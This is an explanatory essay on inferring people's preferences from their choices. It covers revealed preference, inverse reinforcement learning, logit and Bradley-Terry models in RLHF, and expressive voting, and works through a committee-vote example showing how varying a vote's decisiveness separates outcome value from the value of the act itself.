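# Inferring preferences from choices that are partly expressive and partly aimed at outcomes

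## How preferences are inferred from choices

When economists, psychologists and engineers need to know what people want, they mostly infer it from what people choose. Their evidence includes purchases, ballots, driving routes and the thumbs-up a user gives a chatbot's answer. Inferring a preference from a choice requires an assumption about why people choose, usually that they pick an option for what it will bring about. That is often right, but people also choose in order to take a stand, or because they would think less of themselves if they chose otherwise. An observer can then wrongly conclude that someone wants a result when she only wanted to vote for it.

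A committee is deciding whether to give its surplus to a charity. One member would rather keep the money, but she votes for the donation because she would feel mean voting against it. If a machine that will later manage the committee's accounts used the standard methods to infer her preferences from this vote, it would conclude that she wants the charity to have the money.

### Revealed preference

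In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. Economists call the resulting approach *revealed preference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest version of the definition: for a given person, X is at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. If she never chooses Y when X is available, she strictly prefers X. By this definition, the committee member prefers the donation as long as she always votes for it, and there is nothing further to ask, since "preference" is just a summary of her choices.

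The definition works well only if people choose consistently. Someone who takes X when she could have had Y shouldn't elsewhere take Y when she could have had X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a sensible person who does this. Erna, a dinner guest, is offered a fruit basket that holds one last apple, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Under the simple definition, her first choice implies that taking nothing is at least as good as taking the apple, and her second implies the reverse, so she must be indifferent between them. But she isn't indifferent, because she would like an apple and doesn't like to take the last piece of fruit. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" as different options, but only if the economist already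 knows that being the last piece matters to Erna, which her choices were supposed to reveal.

Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, and they still dispute what preferences are. Behaviourists treat preferences as only patterns in choice. Mentalists treat them as states of mind that help to cause choices. One mentalist, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), criticises revealed-preference theory at length. A machine that acts on someone's behalf can hardly stay neutral in this dispute, because it has to decide what to do in situations where she has never chosen, such as whether to send the money when nobody is voting. A behaviourist could reply that preferences cover hypothetical choices too, but the machine still has to infer those from her actual choices, which requires a theory of why she voted as she did.

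### From behaviour to a reward function

Machine-learning researchers developed a version of this inference called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or to each action in it, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL reverses this process. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

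Drivers make a good example. The *state* is where the car is, and perhaps how heavy the traffic is; the *action* is the turn that the driver takes; the *reward* $r(s,a)$ is how good or bad that stretch of driving is for her. Since a turn also determines which roads she can take next, its full value includes what comes later:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from there, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The learner sees the states and actions but not $r$. It starts from a guess at $r$, computes how someone with that reward would drive, compares the result with real trips and corrects the guess. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the correction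 is a subtraction in the popular "maximum entropy" form of IRL. If real drivers cover more miles of motorway than the simulated ones, the reward for motorway goes up. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Inferring the drivers' reward function is more useful than just copying their behavior because the reward function still applies when the roads change. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes the reward function as generally the most robust and transferable way to represent a task. But mistakes in it transfer too. A machine that wrongly infers that the committee member wants donations will carry that error into situations with no motion and no show of hands.

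### The logit choice rule

Real people don't choose the same way every time, so most current methods assume only that they choose better options *more often*. The standard form of this assumption is the logit choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. If $v(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ controls how reliably value guides choice. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options A and B the rule reduces to

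$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,[\,v(A) - v(B)\,]$$

which lets an observer turn a frequency into a value difference. Say the committee member has voted for 80 out of 100 similar donations. The odds are 4 to 1, the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and so with $\beta$ set to 1 voting for a donation is worth 1.39 units more to her than voting against. If the learner also equates the value of a vote with the value of its result, then 1.39 is her *outcome gain*: how much better she finds the outcome of one option than that of the other, her concern for the charity included. Nothing in the arithmetic supports that last step.

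Rawat and Rust distinguish two readings of the same formula. In Bayesian IRL, the randomness represents the chooser's errors. In the economists' version, she makes no errors but responds to considerations that the observer can't see, which could seem to include a wish to take a stand. But in that model, the hidden considerations average zero for every option and are drawn afresh at each choice. Her reluctance to look mean by voting against charity pushes the same way every time, so it ends up in the estimated value and not in the noise.

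Ordinary people seem to reason about each other in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) had participants sort many decisions made by other people by how strongly each one indicated a preference. The results favoured the idea that people use a model of how preferences lead to decisions to work back from a decision to a preference, over the rival idea that they just add up surface features of the decision. The logit rule is one model of how preferences lead to decisions.

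A learner need not settle on a single estimate. Ramachandran and Amir treat each action as evidence that shifts probability among candidate reward functions. With only two candidates the calculation is short. Under the candidate "for", the donation is worth 1 unit more to the committee member than keeping the money; under "against", it is worth 1 unit less. With $\beta = 1$, the logit rule gives a probability of 0.73 that she votes yes if "for" is true, and 0.27 if "against" is true. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives, after one yes vote,

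$$P(\text{for} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

Each further yes vote multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After three yes votes, the odds are 20 to 1 and the learner is 95 per cent sure that she wants the donations to go through. The learner's list of hypotheses included the correct account of what she hopes for, but the learner has nearly ruled it out. More votes of the same kind will only make the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion.

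### Comparisons, corrections and off-switches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models on people's judgements, applies the same rule to pairs. A person sees two answers and picks one. With two options the logit rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

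Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, so that this formula gives high probability to the picks people made. Then they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If 80 per cent of raters pick A, the fitted scores will differ by about 1.39, as with the votes. The difference is the same whether the raters would like to receive answer A or thought one ought to approve of it.

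*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to any human behaviour. The method requires the set of options the person was choosing from, whether or not anyone listed them, and a *grounding*, a function that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The logit rule then applies, with the reward of the robot's behaviour in place of $v$.

A robot can learn about a person's preferences even from being switched off. The person could have pressed the off button or done nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the path the robot was about to take, and pressing the button corresponds to its path so far followed by standing still. The press therefore shows a preference for the second path over the first, and the robot can infer that it was heading for something bad. The same method works for physical corrections, spoken instructions, and even the state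 of a room. If the carpet between the door and the goal is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

The committee member can vote for or against the donation, and the natural grounding maps "for" to a world where the charity gets the money. The learner's calculation then leaves out the vote itself. One vote rarely decides the result, and the formalism can represent this, because a grounding can map an option to a range of possible results with probabilities attached. But this correction moves the learner's estimate in the wrong direction, because the learner has to infer a stronger desire for the donation when her vote is less likely to decide the result. If her vote is decisive only one time in ten, a yes vote produces, on average, only a tenth of the outcome gain, so the learner has to raise its estimate of that gain from 1.39 to 13.9 to explain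 the same 80 votes in 100.

Jeon and colleagues don't claim that their formalism fits every type of feedback. They also warn that a robot with the wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### What choices leave open

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, given the assumed model of choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states formally that an IRL learner can't distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under its model, however much data it has.

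If the learner assumes only that people behave optimally, a reward that is the same everywhere explains anything they do, because every action is then as good as every other. Ng and Russell called the general problem of many rewards fitting the same behaviour *degeneracy*, and suggested heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. The logit rule handles the constant reward better, since equal values predict a roughly even split, which doesn't fit 80 votes out of 100. It still can't detect a constant added to the value of every option, because the formula uses only the differences between values.

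Choices also leave the scale of a person's values open. The rule contains only the product of $\beta$ and the value difference, so the figure of 1.39 fits a person with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1.39 as well as a person with $\beta = 10$ and a difference of 0.139. She may care a good deal and choose sloppily, or hardly care and choose precisely. This makes no difference when ranking one person's options, but it matters when weighing her stake in the donation against somebody else's.

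Longer sequences of behaviour bring further ambiguities. In a four-state toy problem from Ramachandran and Amir, someone keeps returning to the same places, and a high reward at any of three of the states would explain it. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which rewards produce the same logit behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes.

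All of these problems arise even if the learner is right about why people choose. Researchers have worked to relax the assumption that people choose well. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the tastes of someone who is still discovering them, like a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer makes mistakes, but she is still trying to find a good film. Nearly all of this work still assumes that **a choice is evidence about the value of its outcome**.

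Sometimes this assumption is built into the notation. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states alone, because there is usually little information about the value of actions and they want to avoid overfitting. That is reasonable for a robot in a maze, but it means that a voter's raising a hand can have no value of its own unless the state records who raised theirs. Other models, such as the one Rawat and Rust use, let the reward depend on the action, so they can represent the committee member's motive, but it is harder to identify that motive from the data. Suppose for simplicity that her vote always decides the matter. Her 1.39 could consist entirely of outcome gain. It could also be an outcome gain of −1, because she would rather keep the money, plus 2.39 for the act of voting yes. Both accounts predict the same 80 votes in 100, but a machine with access to the bank account should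 send the money if the first is true and keep it if the second is.

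## What makes a choice expressive

A committee member may care how she votes on a donation even when she knows her vote can't change the result. She then has a reason for her vote that doesn't depend on where the money goes. This is her *expressive aim*, the part of her reason for a choice that depends on making it, or on being known to have made it, regardless of what it brings about. Her *outcome aim* is the part that depends on what the choice brings about, for her or for anyone else.

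An expressive aim can have several sources. A person may value the act itself, even if it changes nothing and nobody learns of it (*act value*). She may care what others will infer about her from it (*social image*), or what she will later infer about herself (*self-image*). Most choices combine an expressive aim with an aim at some outcome. The economist Bryan Caplan observes in his lecture notes *Expressive Voting* that people send get-well cards without expecting to cure anyone, and buy perfume partly for the image in the advertisements. He doesn't buy a pickaxe for its image, however.

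### Votes that almost never decide anything

Economists and political scientists came to this subject through a puzzle about elections. Suppose a voter would gain the equivalent of $10,000 if her candidate won, and has a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, too little to justify the walk to the polling station. If people voted only to affect the result, almost nobody would vote in a large election, yet millions do.

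In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed that people also vote out of duty. In their "calculus of voting", a citizen votes if the reward $R$ is positive:

$$R = pB - C + \text{duty}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that her vote decides the election, $B$ is how much better off she'd be if her candidate won, and $C$ is the cost of voting. When $pB$ is close to zero, she votes if her sense of duty outweighs the cost.

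In their survey of the competing definitions, *Expressive Political Behaviour*, Hamlin and Jennings (2011) report a common complaint that ideas of this kind are ad hoc, because a theorist can make any act look rational by adding a taste for it. They accept that a good theory has to explain where the taste comes from. They also point out that since nobody has a duty to vote for any particular candidate, duty can lead people to vote but can't affect whom they choose.

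The duty to vote causes little difficulty for inferring preferences from votes, because it adds the same amount to the value of every ballot and so cancels out of the logit choice rule. The difficulty comes from the value people attach to voting *a particular way*, which differs between ballots.

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky made this the centre of their book *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In Caplan's exposition of their argument, a voter prefers policy A to policy B if

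$$pI_A + E_A > pI_B + E_B$$

where $I$ is the policy's instrumental value to her and $E$ is the expressive value of voting for it. She gets the expressive value whether or not her side wins, but her vote brings her the instrumental value only if it is decisive. When she orders chicken in a restaurant, she is nearly certain to get chicken, so $p$ is about 1 and a dollar of one kind of value counts as much as a dollar of the other. When $p$ is one in a million, she will give up a dollar's worth of expressive value only for a million dollars' worth of better policy. If one politician's policies are $1,000 better for her and his rival has a great smile, then with a one-in-100,000 chance of being decisive she votes for the smile as long as it's worth more than a cent to her.

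Caplan also describes an electorate deciding whether to declare war on a hated enemy. Each person who votes yes feels like a brave patriot, which is worth $100 to them, but a war would cost each citizen $100,000. Everyone whose chance of deciding the vote is below one in a thousand therefore votes yes. The country goes to war unanimously, and everyone ends up $99,900 worse off. An observer who took the ballots as evidence of the outcome people wanted would conclude that they all wanted a war.

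Two of Caplan's colleagues, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, object that the argument discounts the value of the outcome by the chance of making a difference, but doesn't discount the good feeling. Nobody feels like a great person for giving a penny to charity, so they see no reason anyone should feel like one for casting a vote that costs her less than a penny on average. The good feeling may also shrink with the chance of making a difference. Caplan replies that Brennan and Lomasky's version fits better with introspection, which is weak evidence. Experimenters can test this by varying the chance and seeing whether the expressive part shrinks with it.

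The philosopher Robert Nozick's notion of *symbolic utility*, from a 1993 book, suggests why it might not shrink. An act can stand for something, such as being a generous person, and the value of what it stands for can pass to the act itself. An act can stand for generosity without causing anything, so a low chance of success needn't reduce its symbolic value in proportion. Nozick thought a rational person should weigh symbolic utility alongside the value of what an act is likely to cause and of what it is evidence for. But symbolic value needn't be constant. If a vote costs nothing and changes nothing, people may stop seeing it as a sign of generosity, in which case Hanson and Cowen would be right.

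### Ana's vote

Brennan and Lomasky's comparison assumes that voters always pick the option with the higher total. Combining it with the logit choice rule, and adding a term for social image, gives a model that an observer can fit to how often people vote each way:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = pD + e + m$$

The *chance of taking effect*, $p$, is the probability that the choice decides the outcome. $D$ is how much more she gains if the outcome is yes rather than no. $e$ is the act value of voting yes rather than no, and $m$ is the contribution of social image. The noise scale $\beta$ is 1, so all the terms are in log-odds.

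Ana sits on a committee that votes by secret ballot on whether to give its money to charity. She would rather the committee kept the money, and $D = -2$, which already includes the value she places on the gain to the people the charity helps. But she thinks supporting a charity is the right way to vote, and this gives a yes vote an act value of $e = 1$. Nobody will find out how she voted, so $m = 0$.

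If Ana's vote alone decides the outcome, the log-odds of a yes are $-2 + 1 = -1$, and she votes yes 27 per cent of the time. If her vote decides only one time in ten, the log-odds are $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$, and she votes yes 69 per cent of the time. If it decides half the time, she is equally likely to vote yes or no. As $p$ approaches zero, her probability of voting yes approaches 73 per cent, the rate produced by an act value of 1 alone.

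An observer who attributes her choices entirely to the outcome will misjudge her preference in both situations. From the 69 per cent, he'd infer that $0.1 \times D = 0.8$, so the donation is worth 8 to her. From the 27 per cent, he'd infer that it's worth −1. The first estimate has the wrong sign, and the second understates her opposition to the donation.

Some of the model's simplifications matter. It treats $e$ as the same at every $p$, which Hanson and Cowen would dispute. The relevant $p$ is the chance Ana believes in, whatever the true chance is. The model also has no term for self-image. If Ana cares what she can infer about herself from her vote, the observer's estimate of $e$ will include that concern unless he can separate the two.

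### Where the expressive value comes from

Ana's numbers come from an example in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics* (Hillman, 2009). Two taxpayers vote on whether to pay for a transfer to a third person, which goes ahead only if both agree. Each gains 1 from voting yes and loses 2 if the transfer happens. If both vote yes, both end up at −1. If one votes yes and the other blocks the transfer, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. So each would most like to vote yes and have the other veto the transfer. In one equilibrium, each votes yes half the time. A yes vote is then decisive half the time, which is also Ana's break-even point. With many voters, nobody expects to be decisive, so everyone votes yes, the transfer passes, and everyone ends up at −1.

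Hillman explains the gain of 1 as *identity confirmation*. People choose an identity that pleases them or will please others, and get utility from acts that confirm it. A person's actual character doesn't enter into Hillman's formula for expressive utility, so someone who is stingy with her own money can enjoy voting like a generous person. The identity that pleases her may also conflict with the one that pleases other people. One of Hillman's examples is an academic who thinks his paper is fine but rewrites it to suit the referees. He gains his peers' approval but loses some of his own, so in the model $m$ conflicts with his self-image.

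Hillman calls a person's behaviour "deceptive" if she would choose differently were her choice decisive. By this definition, Ana's yes votes in the ten-to-one case are mostly deceptive, since she would usually vote no if her vote were decisive. The label suggests that her material interest is what she really wants and that her expressive preference is a pretence. Hamlin and Jennings disagree. In their view, neither kind of preference is the true one by definition, and the closest thing to a true preference is probably the choice a person makes when both kinds of reason have their proper weight.

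On their view, letting people decide alone may not reveal $D$. Hamlin and Jennings describe a committee member who would favour one option if she considered only the results and another if she considered only what her vote expressed. Even if she were the whole committee, she might still choose the second, because her expressive reasons would remain. If Ana's act value were 3 instead of 1, she would vote yes 73 per cent of the time when deciding alone, even though she would still prefer the committee to keep the money.

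Hamlin and Jennings also think identity is too narrow. In their survey, they say that people also express moral views, and sometimes what social pressure requires of them. They separate reasons that concern an act itself from reasons that concern what follows from it. Some reasons of the first kind aren't expressive, since someone who eats a favourite fruit for the taste enjoys the act but isn't saying anything by it. They therefore count behaviour as expressive only so far as it comes from the *meaning* of the act. That meaning must also be part of why the person acts. Someone who cries out after hitting her thumb with a hammer expresses pain, but she didn't cry out in order to express it. In a 2009 draft, Hamlin and Jennings had defined the idea more loosely, describing a purely expressive person as someone who does a thing simply in order to do it.

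Choice data won't always be enough to make such a fine distinction. If the yes button were easier to reach than the no button, Ana would press it more often at every value of $p$, and the observer would estimate a higher $e$. He would need to know about the buttons to see that the increase had no meaning.

In 1995 the economist Timur Kuran, writing about why people misstate their opinions in public, divided the payoff from taking a position into three parts. *Intrinsic* utility comes from the resulting social decision, *reputational* utility from how others respond, and *expressive* utility from being true to one's own preferences. The first two correspond roughly to $pD$ and $m$. The third is easy to confuse with $e$, but the two can favor opposite choices. If Ana privately wants the committee to keep the money, Kuran's expressive utility gives her a reason to vote *no*, since a yes misrepresents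 her, while Hillman's gives her a reason to vote *yes*, because a yes lets her see herself as generous. Both kinds of motive seem real, and the model's $e$ is the net effect of whichever ones attach to the act.

This flexibility makes expressive theories hard to refute. People who support a hopeless candidate often vote for their second choice to keep out a third, which seems to show clearly that they care about the result. Hamlin and Jennings relay Brennan's answer that voters can boo as well as cheer, and that voting for the second choice may be the best way to boo the third. But if a theory can explain both a vote for one's favourite and a vote for one's second choice, neither vote is much evidence for it. Testing the theory requires an independent measure of what the voter is expressing, or a situation in which expressing a view and caring about the outcome would lead to different votes.

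### Four hard cases

People also vote for charities because they care about the people who benefit, want to set an example, or misunderstand what the vote will do. The same vote can come from any of these motives, only some of which are expressive.

Social image can matter even in a secret vote. Ana might want to mention over dinner that she backed the charity, and if she dislikes lying, she has to actually back it. Hamlin and Jennings consider a motive of this sort, where the secret vote isn't itself an expression but lets the voter express herself elsewhere without hypocrisy. In this case, $m$ is zero only if the vote is secret and she doesn't expect the subject to come up. Altruism is easier to separate from act value because it works through the result. Ana's concern for the charity's clients is part of $D$, so it gives her less reason to vote yes as $p$ falls, and none if she is certain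 her vote can't matter.

A voter's belief about $p$ could still mislead an observer. Hillman takes people's regret over how they voted as clear evidence of expressive voting, since a different vote would almost certainly have left the result unchanged. But a voter who overestimates the power of her vote would also regret it, for a reason unrelated to expression.

An anonymous gift is a harder case because the money does reach the recipient, and the giver may simply want that. The economist James Andreoni added another motive, the *warm glow* people get from their own giving. In his model, the giver cares about the total the charity receives and also, separately, about the part that came from her. These motives would lead to different reactions if a stranger gave the same amount before she could. A pure altruist would be delighted, since the charity has the money and she has kept hers, while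 someone who wanted the warm glow would have missed the chance to get it.

"Warm glow" covers both act value and self-image. We can also separate these by asking whether a donor would still give if she knew she'd forget about it tomorrow. If she gives for her self-image, she would have much less reason to, because she couldn't draw conclusions about herself from a gift she doesn't remember, whereas act value doesn't depend on remembering.

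A person may give because she thinks she must, and feel little satisfaction afterwards. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) argues that such motives explain a good deal of behaviour in anonymous, one-shot games with money, where reputation can't be the reason. It argues that the experiments are better explained by people wanting to follow their own norms, whatever the monetary results, than by theories in which people care about each other's payoffs. The value of following a norm for its own sake is act value, but people can also keep to their principles for the results. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, notes that others can count on a principled person to resist temptation, and someone might stick to her principles in order to be trusted. That reason doesn't apply to a gift that stays anonymous.

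Hillman is much quicker to call anonymous giving expressive. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one participant some money and lets her share it with a stranger. Hillman argues that givers can't be aiming to benefit others, because they don't know who will get the money and the recipients may be better off than they are. That doesn't follow, because people can care about strangers and give because they reasonably guess that a stranger would like some money.

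Hillman's more interesting case is a story about two travellers and a child who is selling trinkets when she should be in school. One traveller explains that buying from her will encourage her parents to keep her out of class. The other agrees not to buy, but later sneaks back and does. He has no use for the trinkets and eventually throws them away. Hillman concludes that he bought them to feel generous. Since he hid the purchase from his companion, he probably wasn't trying to impress her. But he may have been trying to help the child, either because he doubted his companion's argument or because he thought the child needed the money that day more than a morning at school.

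Suppose a woman buys a hybrid car. It saves petrol and cuts her emissions slightly, her neighbours notice it, and she likes being the kind of person who drives one. She is certain to get the car and its lower emissions, so $p$ is 1, even though her contribution to slowing climate change is tiny. That contribution is a small part of $D$. In an election, by contrast, the effect is large but one vote is very unlikely to bring it about. A learner that confuses the two cases will misestimate how strongly she feels about the climate.

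The petrol savings alone might have been enough to make her buy it. Hillman calls such behaviour "insignificantly expressive", because the person would have done the same without the expressive part. In that case, a learner that ignores $e$ and $m$ would correctly infer that she wants the car but overestimate how much. The overestimate could matter if the learner later chose between a hybrid and something else for her.

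A man boycotts a clothing company because of how it treats its workers. Nobody joins him, and the company won't notice one lost customer. If he knows this and still refuses to buy, he probably does so because he values the refusal itself. If he instead believes that the company will respond, he is aiming at an outcome and his estimate of $p$ is mistaken. Hamlin and Jennings cite an experiment by Tyran and Engelmann in which consumers often approved of boycotts for expressive reasons when boycotts were ineffective as a means of pressure.

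Caplan similarly distinguishes expressive voters, who know that feel-good policies don't work, from "rationally irrational" voters, who believe that they do. The latter can keep their false beliefs because acting on them has so little effect on their own lives. Hamlin and Jennings suggest that voters' responses to information could distinguish the two groups. Voters who change their minds after learning the facts were mistaken, while those who still vote the same way were more likely expressing something. The test isn't perfect, since people who enjoy a false belief may also ignore the correction.

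The man might also be boycotting the company so that his children learn to care about how workers are treated. Teaching them is an outcome aim, though it may look expressive, because he wants them to turn out a certain way. It needs an audience, as social image does, but he cares about what they'll do later, not what they think of him. If he could get the same result by giving them a good book, he might go back to buying the clothes.

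### Where consequences end

The teaching case raises the question of what should count as a consequence. In *Social preferences or sacred values*, Chen and Schonger (2022) divide motives into those that respond to consequences and those that respond to "the decision per se", and propose a method for detecting the second kind from people's choices. A person who cares only about the consequences $x$ has a utility function $u(x)$, one who cares only about the decision $d$ has $u(d)$, and one who cares about both has $u(x,d)$.

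This division doesn't match the one between outcome and expressive aims. When people think better of Ana because she voted yes, their opinions are effects of her vote, so they are part of $x$. When someone votes for a party that can't win in order to send the other parties a message, the effect on those parties is also part of $x$. Chen and Schonger's division therefore groups act value with the decision and social image with the consequences.

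Their distinction may well be better for moral philosophy, since a person who gives to charity in order to be admired isn't acting on principle. But for inferring what *result* a person wants, it makes sense to group social image with act value, even though it is an effect in the ordinary sense. Ana gets whatever admiration a yes vote brings her even if the donation fails, so admiration doesn't belong with $pD$, and an observer can't infer from a strong wish for it where she wants the money to go.

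A voter who wants to influence the other parties has an outcome aim, and Chen and Schonger's line correctly classifies it as one. But the message gets through even if her party loses, so its value isn't multiplied by the chance of deciding the election. Suppose Ana voted yes partly so that the announced count would be close and the chairman would bring a better proposal next year. An observer who fits $pD + e + m$ to her votes will include that motive in his estimate of $e$ and overestimate how expressive she is. To avoid this, he'd have to add a second outcome to the model, with its own gain and its own chance of taking effect.

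A broader objection is that every expressive motive is an outcome aim under another description. On this view, if Ana votes yes, one result is a world in which she stood up for the charity, and because she prefers that world, she is choosing an outcome. Hamlin and Jennings concede that any rational action serves some purpose and so is instrumental in a broad sense. The objection redescribes Ana's options in the same way that an economist made sense of Erna, the dinner guest from the revealed-preference example, by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple".

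The redescription works. Ana's preferences can be written as values for four complete outcomes, with "the committee keeps the money and Ana voted no" set to zero:

| | Charity gets the money | Committee keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Ana voted yes | −1 | 1 |
| Ana voted no | −2 | 0 |

Moving from right to left in either row lowers the value to her by 2, which is $D$, and moving from the bottom row to the top raises it by 1, which is $e$. If she maximises expected value over these four outcomes, subject to the same noise as before, she votes yes 27 per cent of the time when she alone decides and 69 per cent when she decides one time in ten. These rates are the same under both descriptions, so no observation of her votes could favour one over the other.

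However, the distinction remains, as the difference between the columns and the rows. Ana's vote determines the row for certain, but affects the column only with probability $p$. Predicting how she will vote in a bigger committee still requires knowing how much she cares about the row and how much she cares about the column. A learner that records only where the money ended up can't distinguish the rows, so it will misread her preferences however broadly its designers define "outcome".

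The model can split Ana's values into $D$ and $e$ only because having voted yes is worth the same to her in both columns of the table. If she felt proud of her vote only when the charity got the money, her inclination to vote yes would depend on how likely the others were to carry the donation without her, and there would be no single number $e$ to find. A similar problem arises in one version of Hanson and Cowen's objection, in which people feel better about a vote when they personally made the difference.

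The distinction matters even more when Ana hands the decision to somebody else. Suppose a machine takes over the committee's accounts and tries to give her what she wants. It can choose the column, but it can't make it true that Ana voted yes. If it sends the money, she bears the loss of 2 without the vote that made up for half of it. Whether the machine should give any weight to her wish to have supported the charity is a further, moral question, but that question can't arise if the machine has recorded the wish as a desire for the charity to have the money.

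Ana could tell the machine what to do, but giving an instruction is also an act. If she thinks it wrong to vote against a charity, she may think it just as wrong to order a machine to give it nothing, and her instruction will then have its own act value. The instruction would be better evidence than her vote in one respect, because the machine will carry it out, so $p$ is 1. But under the model, she would still tell it to give the money away 27 per cent of the time.

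## Varying how much a choice affects the outcome

Ana votes yes 69 per cent of the time when her vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the outcome, and 27 per cent of the time when she decides alone. Many combinations of outcome gain and act value would produce either rate by itself. But $p$, the probability that her vote decides, multiplies only the outcome gain, so an observer who knows how often she votes yes at two values of $p$ can work out both the outcome gain and the act value.

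### Solving for Ana's two aims

Since the ballot is secret, the observer can leave out social image. He converts the two rates to log-odds, −1 and 0.8, and writes one equation for each:

$$D + e = -1$$

$$0.1D + e = 0.8$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $e$ and leaves $0.9D = -1.8$, so $D = -2$, and putting that back into either equation gives $e = 1$. These are the values that produced her votes. For any two chances $p_1$ and $p_2$ with log-odds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the solution is

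$$D = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{p_1 - p_2}, \qquad e = L_1 - p_1 D$$

Both numbers are still measured relative to the noise in her choices, as with any logit estimate. Their signs and ratio don't depend on the noise scale, as long as it is the same at both values of $p$.

The two values of $p$ need to be far apart. With 100 votes at each of Ana's two values, the standard error on $D$ is about 0.35, so the observer can be confident that $D$ is negative. If he had watched her at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the standard error would be about 3, and he'd learn almost nothing about what she wants done with the money.

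The calculation also assumes that the effects of the two aims add together and that neither aim changes when $p$ does. $D$ can easily change by accident. For example, an experimenter who lowers $p$ by enlarging the committee may also change how much money is at stake and how many people pay. It is safer to keep the committee as it is and convince Ana that a lottery will determine whether her vote counts.

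Making sure that $e$ stays fixed is harder. Hanson and Cowen suspected that people feel less good about a vote when it is less likely to matter. If the good feeling shrank in exact proportion to $p$, Ana's log-odds would be $p$ times a constant, and her two rates would fall on the same side of 50 per cent. They don't, so some of her act value must remain at low $p$, but part of it could still shrink. Suppose $D$ is really −3 and the act is worth $1 + p$ to her, so that a vote which certainly counts feels twice as good as one which certainly doesn't. Her log-odds are then $-3p + 1 + p$, or $1 - 2p$, the same as before at every value of $p$, so the observer would still report $D = -2$ however many values he tried.

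So this method separates what is proportional to $p$ from what isn't, and pride that depends on having made a difference is included in the estimate of $D$. Testing more values of $p$ can help the observer detect other failures. The model predicts that Ana's log-odds lie on a straight line that passes through zero at $p = 0.5$. If she voted yes 70 per cent of the time at $p = 0.5$, the observer would know that one of his assumptions was wrong.

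### Why people who care only about results don't change

The observer's equations rely on the logit rule. Chen and Schonger's method for detecting motives that attach to the decision itself relies on a much weaker assumption. It predicts that a person who cares only about consequences should make the same choice at every value of $p$.

Suppose someone has to choose X or Y. With probability $p$ her choice takes effect, and otherwise a fixed result Z happens. The theorem assumes that she has a consistent ranking of results and that she respects *stochastic dominance*. One lottery dominates another if, for every result, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting something at least that good. She respects dominance if she never chooses a lottery that is worse in this sense.

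*Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) proves the theorem in two steps. Suppose the decision-maker chooses X at some $p$ above zero.

1. She must like X at least as much as Y. If she liked Y better, then "Y with probability $p$, otherwise Z" would dominate "X with probability $p$, otherwise Z", because the two lotteries differ only where Y replaces X. By choosing X she would have picked the dominated lottery.
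2. Now change the probability to any other value $p'$. Since X is at least as good as Y, "X with probability $p'$, otherwise Z" dominates "Y with probability $p'$, otherwise Z". So X is still a best choice for her.

For someone who maximises expected utility, the same result takes one line. The difference between her options is

$$[\,p\,u(X) + (1-p)\,u(Z)\,] - [\,p\,u(Y) + (1-p)\,u(Z)\,] = p\,[\,u(X) - u(Y)\,]$$

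and changing $p$ changes the size of this difference but never its sign. Lowering the chance that a gift goes through makes giving cheaper, but it makes the gift less useful by exactly the same factor. Chen and Schonger used dominance because people often violate expected utility theory, and an experiment that assumed it couldn't tell them which part of their hypothesis had failed. Several rival theories of risky choice, including cumulative prospect theory, respect dominance too.

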